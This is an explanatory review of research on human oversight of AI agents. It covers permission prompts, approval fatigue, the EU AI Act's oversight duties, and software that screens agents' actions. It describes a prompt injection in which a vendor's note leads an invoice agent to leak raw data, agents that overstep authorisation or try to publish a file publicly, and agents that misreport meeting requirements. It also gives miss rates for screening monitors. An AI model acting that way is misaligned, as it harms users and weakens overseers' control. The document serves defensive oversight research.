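An overseer who watches an agent has to notice the problem and act on it unprompted. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, video and social media websites, each with one such pattern. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks on their own and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. To oversee it, they watched a recording of Operator at work. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

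Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. Oversight did better on ten patterns and worse on two. On the remaining four, everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions. (The paper counts 14 of 16 as improvements, which includes those four ties.)

Much of this success was due to the agent. The researchers had earlier run Operator alone on the same websites, where it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and paused to ask its user about the other 5. Those five are the best test of human judgement because the agent left the decision to a person.

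| Dark pattern | What it does | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects a harmful option in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | Uses confusing wording to get consent | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Presses people to reveal more than they need to | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | Disguises something relevant or makes it look unimportant | 20% | 33% |
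| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Across these five, the average rose from 33% to 54%. Oversight seems to have helped, but participants still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the drop for forced registration may well be due to chance.

Participants did better when overseeing an agent than when working alone, although they more often said they had noticed no dark pattern (66% of cases, compared with 59%). Tang and colleagues found that people often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them from manipulations they had not noticed, but left the task unfinished.

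Participants also focused narrowly on whatever the agent was doing. One participant, whose agent had selected a product, said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The task may have been harder because participants watched a recording and could not question the agent or take over the browser.

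### Do experienced users check less, or differently?

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer of its actions individually. In Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

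This could be growing over-trust, if users switch off approval prompts after too short a period without problems to justify it. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. New users have little need to interrupt an agent that waits for permission at every step, while users who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong and may have learned when that is likely.

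The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users monitor agents, though not very strong evidence. Most of the interruptions that Anthropic classified had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that a user would notice a destructive command in time to stop it. Deleting a folder takes far less time than the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds.

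Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them, and the default settings steered beginners towards approving each action. Software is also easier to test than most work, so the shift might look different in law or medicine. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while others gave up on it. In that case, the figures would be weak evidence of how any one person changes.

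A survey by a different team supports both sides. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. These types ranged from accessing the internet to reading passwords and other secrets. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review less closely when the agent did ask for approval, and were no more likely to use safeguards to compensate. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what agents did.

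Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a secret may leave no trace in the code. Developers' reasons for intervening suggest that they watch mainly for wasted work. While 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command.

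Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who rely heavily on agents hear more about their failures and also have more approval prompts to get through. All of these figures come from developers' own reports, not from observing them at work.

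Code review records show a similar trend with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written by AI agents. From their earliest reviews to their latest, the share of requests they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. As with other approval rates, the reviewers may have become less critical, or the agents may have submitted better work. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time the request spent waiting, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading it.

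To tell whether experienced users who switch on automatic approval are over-trusting the agent or monitoring it, researchers would have to run a version of Anthropic's tester experiment on such users, in projects they care about. They would plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the work and count how many users stopped it before it finished. Anthropic's testers were answering prompts, so their 13.6% does not show how well people do when they are only watching.

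## What is human intervention meant to achieve, and what does it require?

Organisations put a person in charge of an agent both to catch harmful actions in time to stop them (security) and to answer for the results (accountability). They often treat these two purposes as one.

The booking case shows how an arrangement can serve one purpose and fail the other. When a stranded customer complains, the travel company can look up who clicked "approve", so it has someone to answer for the cancellations, but that person's approval did not save any of the 11 rooms. Suppose the company replaces the prompt with a rule that blocks every cancellation unless both bookings have the same email address. That rule would have protected all 11 customers. But if a bad cancellation still gets through, the company may struggle to say who should explain it, because nobody had the job of checking it.

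The two purposes can also conflict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention. But if overseers have to file a report whenever they overrule a system, they may let a doubtful output stand because they can't explain their doubt.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues hold that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

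A person overseeing an AI system needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if her organisation ignores her objections by default. She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious she is. On this definition, approval fatigue is at least partly a fault in the design of the job.

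The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer must want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. A more common problem is a conflict of roles, such as when a manager must guard against unfair hiring but also invite only the candidates who look best. A user who oversees her own agent faces the same conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 co-design study, builds on these conditions. It acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

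Sterz and colleagues also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a company can't make someone morally responsible just by naming them as overseer. An employee who had no realistic way to discover that the bookings belonged to different customers was a poor safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame her for that. The racist admissions officer is fully responsible but lacks fitting intentions, and so does more harm than good as a safeguard.

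How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues say they deliberately kept the term vague. Two people could therefore accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether 40 names and a few seconds were enough. The conditions also describe the overseer rather than her results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

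Both tests are useful because results show that oversight is failing and the conditions help to find out why. Anthropic's testers, for instance, had the text of the dangerous command in front of them and could have refused it, so a lack of causal power is unlikely to explain why they rarely did. Inattention, limited expertise and indifference all remain possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

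### What researchers saw in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, reports fieldwork on what overseeing agents involves in practice. They observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks by methods a scientist would accept. They argue that oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails.

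These components overlap with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues but divide the matter differently.

| Sterz and colleagues | Closest match in Passi and Singh | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Control and intervention | Refusing the request would have stopped the cancellations |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | The prompt showed 40 names, but the evidence of a fault was in the individual bookings |
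| Self-control | No separate component | She may have had only seconds, with other work waiting |
| Fitting intentions | No separate component | She wanted the duplicates gone |

Passi and Singh treat intervention as depending on the other three components, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the agents they have observed, builders mostly provide ways to intervene and sometimes to control the agent, but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

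The laboratory's scientists set tasks, ran the agents and then examined the outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. But the team examined its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, and a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer.

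Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, did a quick check of the analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could not reveal every error. Indexes start at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

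The team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent beforehand. A sparse prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a full prompt added intermediate steps and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a full prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so the agent's success would show little about its own competence. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. Outside a test, there is no harm in helping the agent, but a user who has to spell out every detail loses much of the benefit of delegating.

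These episodes come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. They are also not independent support for the argument by Mitchell and colleagues, because Passi had a part in both works. Still, the scientists were experts with time set aside to examine tasks they had designed themselves, and most users have none of those advantages. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone auditing the answer would have had 7,230 words to read.

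### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is the security purpose of oversight. Article 14 does not settle who is responsible for the harm if oversight fails.

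Five abilities make up the core of the article. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must reach its deployer in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
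- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a nearly final version of the Act, find that this list covers causal power and epistemic access well but has little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also think it mixes very concrete demands, such as the stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. The list singles out automation bias, although exhaustion, low motivation and other biases also matter. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

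The Act divides the work between the deployer and the "provider", its term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

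If an agent's prompts hid details that an overseer needed, the provider might be at fault. If the prompts were good but the deployer gave her only three seconds for each, the deployer would have failed to support her. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it. A provider can warn overseers about the bias, but only the deployer can decide how many prompts an employee has to answer in a day.

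None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

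### Does a general-purpose agent count as high-risk?

Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends mainly on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents, rather than on how much damage the agent could do. An agent sold only for managing hotel bookings would probably fall outside the article, because that is not one of the listed uses.

This makes general-purpose agents difficult to classify, since the same agent can cancel bookings and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the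 marketing promotes it. On this reading, an agent advertised as able to do any office work would be high-risk.

A provider that clearly and consistently rules out such uses could keep its agent out of the category. If the travel company then adapted that agent to screen job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose and so could take on a provider's obligations. Requiring a manager to approve each rejection would not keep the agent out of the category. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as saying that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

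The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Someone who lets an agent manage their own email therefore has no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer.

The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and will not be binding even when the European Commission adopts them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So a general-purpose agent with no clear limits on its use probably falls under Article 14, but no court has yet had to decide.

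### Green's case against relying on overseers

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful".

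Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations can make them trust bad advice more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check, which suggests that a law requiring overseers to remain aware of it may not work well. Overriding the system can also make outcomes worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

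Green argues that requiring human oversight also causes harm. The promise that a person will check reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and the court's reassurance means nothing if the score can.

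Requiring human oversight also shifts blame onto less powerful people. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The investigators had become what later writers on agents, including Passi and Singh, call a moral crumple zone. They deserved some of the blame, as Green accepts, but having a human overseer had not protected the man who was arrested, and it gave more powerful people someone to blame.

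The best reply is that Green has shown how badly oversight works when overseers lack what they need. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight entirely, and point to cases where people caught automated errors. Green himself cites one such case, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child welfare screening tool overrode many of its mistakes. Rather than leave algorithms unsupervised, he proposes that agencies justify each system in writing, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. A travel company won't seek public approval for its software, but it could test its oversight by planting ten wrong cancellations in a trial run and counting how many its staff catch.

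The AI Act also avoids a weakness that Green found in earlier laws. If a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation can escape it by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not change a system's classification. Article 14 applies alongside other requirements for high-risk systems, and is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements.

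That reply is weaker against the charge about blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who lacks power or knowledge is not morally responsible, but a company may blame the overseer anyway. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system acceptable, and might make it harder to oppose. This point applies more to police facial recognition than to most agents, since few people object in principle to software that removes duplicate bookings. Green's evidence also comes mainly from tools that advise on one decision at a time. An agent's overseer has to follow a series of actions, so there is little reason to expect oversight of agents to work better.

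### Oversight by more than one person, and before the agent acts

Recent frameworks no longer rely on a single person to watch and catch everything. Gaube and colleagues, whose work grew out of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign and train people. A user who becomes an overseer only because a permission prompt appears would not qualify.

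They also separate oversight into at least three layers. At the travel company, real-time oversight would mean an employee halting a bad batch of cancellations. Systemic oversight would mean someone noticing, over several weeks, that complaints cluster around common surnames, and having the agent's rule changed. Compliance oversight would mean checking that the company was meeting its legal and contractual obligations. Separating these layers makes it harder to blame everything on the employee, because someone else was supposed to look for the pattern.

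In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) think that much of the oversight of agents has to happen before they act. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of having an agent if she reviews every action, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence after it has happened. They propose that she set a "normative agenda" beforehand, made up of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the agenda.

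This arrangement is meant to serve both purposes. The agenda limits what the agent may do, and the person who set it is answerable for the outcome because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, for which different people may be responsible. If nobody had told the booking agent what counted as a duplicate, that would be a failure of specification. If someone had told it to match email addresses and it matched surnames instead, that would be a failure of compliance, and the developer would bear more of the responsibility.

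This philosophical proposal depends on people foreseeing what could go wrong, which Mitchell and colleagues think nobody can fully do. Telling an agent when to stop and ask answers part of this objection, because it can work even if nobody predicts the exact fault. An instruction to ask before cancelling more than ten bookings would have stopped the agent even if nobody had thought about shared surnames. But the employee would still have been looking at the same 40 names.

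## Which forms of intervention work better than approving each action?

An overseer who reads a permission prompt carefully can still approve something harmful, because the prompt shows one step and the harm may depend on earlier steps or on facts the prompt leaves out. Some alternatives give her the missing information. Others depend less on her attention, by limiting what the agent can do or by having software screen its actions, and these have had better results so far. None of the alternatives catches every harmful action. Screening also makes responsibility harder to assign, because no person approved the action that went wrong.

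### Harm that no single step shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The user can recognise the breach only if she knows where the file's contents came from and remembers her own restriction.

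Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The travel company's employee had a similar problem, although nobody had hijacked the agent. The prompt did not show the bookings that contained the evidence against the 11 wrong cancellations.

One remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Monitoring software records each action and tracks which files the agent made from which others, without ever relying on the agent's own account. Before an action with consequences, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also explains the combined effect of the agent's actions in plain language, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor.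 The reviewer can open the events behind that explanation. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to judge that herself.

To test the design, the researchers had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
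|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in their effects comes from how the facts were arranged. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 with the log, a difference that could be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

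Extra information also takes longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the short description would take about 27 minutes and the ledger about 55. Half of what the volunteers saw was harmful, so they were expecting trouble. Hossain and colleagues accept that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare. They have not yet tested what happens when the ledger's summary of the consequences is confident but wrong, which could mislead people.

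The monitoring software can also block an action without asking anyone. The researchers gave two small open-weight models tasks with planted content meant to steer them into a forbidden action. One model carried out the forbidden action in 43.3% of the 120 runs without blocking and 5.0% with it. The other model's results were similar. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent did. When the researchers withheld part of that record and the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 77%.

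### What agents on the market offer

Few users have anything like the ledger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It sorted the ways of involving people, or of inferring what they want, into five categories.

| Mechanism | What the user does | Systems using it, of 21 | Main weakness |
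|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which folders, services or networks the agent may use | 16 | The limits tend to widen |
| Approval during the task | Answers permission prompts | 15 | Approval fatigue |
| Written policies | Writes rules for what the agent may do | 14 | Precise rules are hard to write |
| Trust labels | Marks which data sources to trust | 0 | Few people think about data this way |
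| Intent anchoring | Nothing, because software compares each action with the original request | 0 | The user can't see why it blocked something |

Wang and colleagues conclude that no mechanism gives strong security for little effort. Approval during the task offers strong security in principle, because every sensitive action needs the user's consent, but it requires the most attention. Scope limits require less, but each click on "always allow" widens them, and only two of the systems let users narrow them again. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, since they did not measure effort.

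Policies in ordinary language are easy to write, but the agent itself has to interpret and obey them. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Software can reliably enforce formal rules once someone has written them, but one tool that drafts them automatically missed nearly 30% of the constraints it should have included.

The researchers also treat the popularity of the first three mechanisms as evidence that they work better than automated judgement. That is a weak argument, since a company may add a permission prompt simply because it is easy to build. Products have also changed since the survey, which counted no system that used intent anchoring. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026 and has since made the default for most Claude Code subscribers, does something very close to it by comparing an agent's actions with what its user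 asked for.

Their argument about ambiguity is stronger. A user's request often leaves out facts that determine whether an action is acceptable, and a more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. Someone who asks an agent to remove duplicate bookings may not think to mention that unrelated customers can share a surname.

### Reviewing the plan

Asking the user about such gaps before the agent starts would reach her while she is still thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues favour this, and cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting coding agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. Higher task success does not necessarily mean greater safety.

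Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, and the travel employee would have seen the surname rule in a plan. But approving a plan doesn't protect against problems that arise later. The invoice agent could have presented a good plan, because the vendor's note diverted the agent only after it had started work.

Agents also make small choices that their plans don't include. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them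 arrived at the correct figure. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington state, which the agent had to assume, and only two participants realised that it had done so.

### Better displays of what the agent did

Participants found the agent's full record of text and screenshots long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising finished work. They used a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those tasks were.

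People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can still include a misread page or a guessed price, and a flowchart doesn't show such details. Yet participants felt lost when a summary showed too little of the process.

The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist to the full record, and tested it against the original display with 12 new participants. Participants who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

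The false confidence may have come partly from the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers had based these on the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A summary that repeats the agent's mistakes is a poor tool for finding them. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested drew on a separate record, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log users' confidence did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the information made the difference.

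The people who compared the new interface with the original display could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would check less carefully in everyday life.

Another option is to show users the agent's assumptions while it works. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched their agents for errors, but most found the running record hard to follow, and one said of an agent, "I basically trust it." The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat that lists decisions the agent has made without being told to.

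In a trial with 16 people, the panel helped participants notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. Participants also switched away from the task less, but they reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The tasks were building a prototype web application and generating a video, so the trial is weak evidence about dangerous actions. For the booking agent, a line such as "treating customers with the same surname as one person" could have been enough.

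### Limits and ways to undo

Limits on an agent work even when nobody is paying attention. If an agent is allowed to read files only in one folder, for example, the computer can check every request exactly, without human judgement.

Good limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this work may widen the limits until the agent is barely restricted.

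Limits also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. The invoice agent had to be able to send files to the auditor, so a list of approved recipients would have let report.csv through. A narrower rule might allow only a file that contains totals, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

If limiting an action would prevent useful work, an organisation may be able to make the action reversible instead. Auto mode does not screen an agent's edits to files inside a project, because version control keeps earlier copies that a developer can compare and restore. A travel company could similarly hold each cancelled room for 24 hours and email the customer before releasing it. The 11 customers with valid bookings could then have objected, and they knew better than any overseer whether they still wanted their rooms.

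Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing limits with permission prompts on the same dangerous actions. The case for limits depends less on such an experiment, because a software-enforced limit stops a forbidden action however people behave, while a prompt's success depends on how people respond to it. It is still uncertain whether the people who set the limits will anticipate the right dangers and leave the limits in place.

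### Friction, rotation and planted errors

Organisations can also try to keep overseers alert, and Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to do this. An overseer might record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or, at a critical moment, answer a question such as what assumption her approval rests on. Employers could enforce breaks, split long tasks into shifts, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign the checking to someone who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved.

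Most of these ideas come from research on older automation and on AI that gives advice. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people overseeing agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. For example, if a coding agent made users justify every approval, they might turn the prompts off.

They also suggest reviewing related actions as a batch, which reduces interruptions but doesn't guarantee a better check. The travel employee's 40 cancellations were a batch, but she needed to see the rule behind them or a few pairs of bookings side by side.

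Rotating overseers may help with fatigue, but fresh overseers might still let most dangerous commands through. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about five in six.

Planted errors are more promising. A deployer inserts known faults into an agent's work and measures how many the overseer catches, which an approval rate cannot show. An overseer who misses some can be given a break, a different task or retraining. The planted faults also make real errors seem less rare, which may give people more reason to keep looking. But small tests are imprecise. If an overseer catches three of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could be anything from about 7% to 65%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Staff might then learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better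 at finding real ones.

### Software that screens the agent's actions

With automated screening, a person sees only some of the agent's actions, or none. In Anthropic's auto mode, harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without screening. An AI model quickly checks riskier actions and rechecks any it flags more carefully. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the check. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

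In an example from Anthropic's own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. Someone skimming permission prompts might not have noticed that this upload was to a public site.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the system. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' everyday work, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 were found because an employee refused them or a later review flagged them, so the sample may leave out the ones that are hardest to notice.

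Anthropic could have chosen a stricter system by using the quick check alone, which missed 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the more careful check cut the interruptions to about a twentieth but let more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to a program, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. These errors fit Wang and colleagues' point about ambiguity, because the model could identify what the action would do but had to infer whether the user wanted it.

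Later results look better, although they cover different dangers. In the August tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands. In flagged sessions from real work, serious harm the user had not explicitly requested was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), though users had chosen their own mode.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the screening in response, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents running Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and no attempt succeeded. This may be due mainly to the models themselves, because on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them without screening.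 The effect of screening is clearer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its own automatic review switched on.

### Ten dangerous actions

A check that catches 89% of dangerous actions is likely to miss at least one over repeated attempts. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions over several months, and the check's results are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the check would have to catch about 99.5% of dangerous actions.

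Real failures are probably not independent. If the screening model misreads a single instruction as consent to ten deletions, it may well allow them all. The chance that at least one dangerous action gets through would then be lower than 69%, but more would get through when the check failed. On average, 1.1 of the ten would get through whether or not the failures were independent. An overseer who caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through an average of 8.6.

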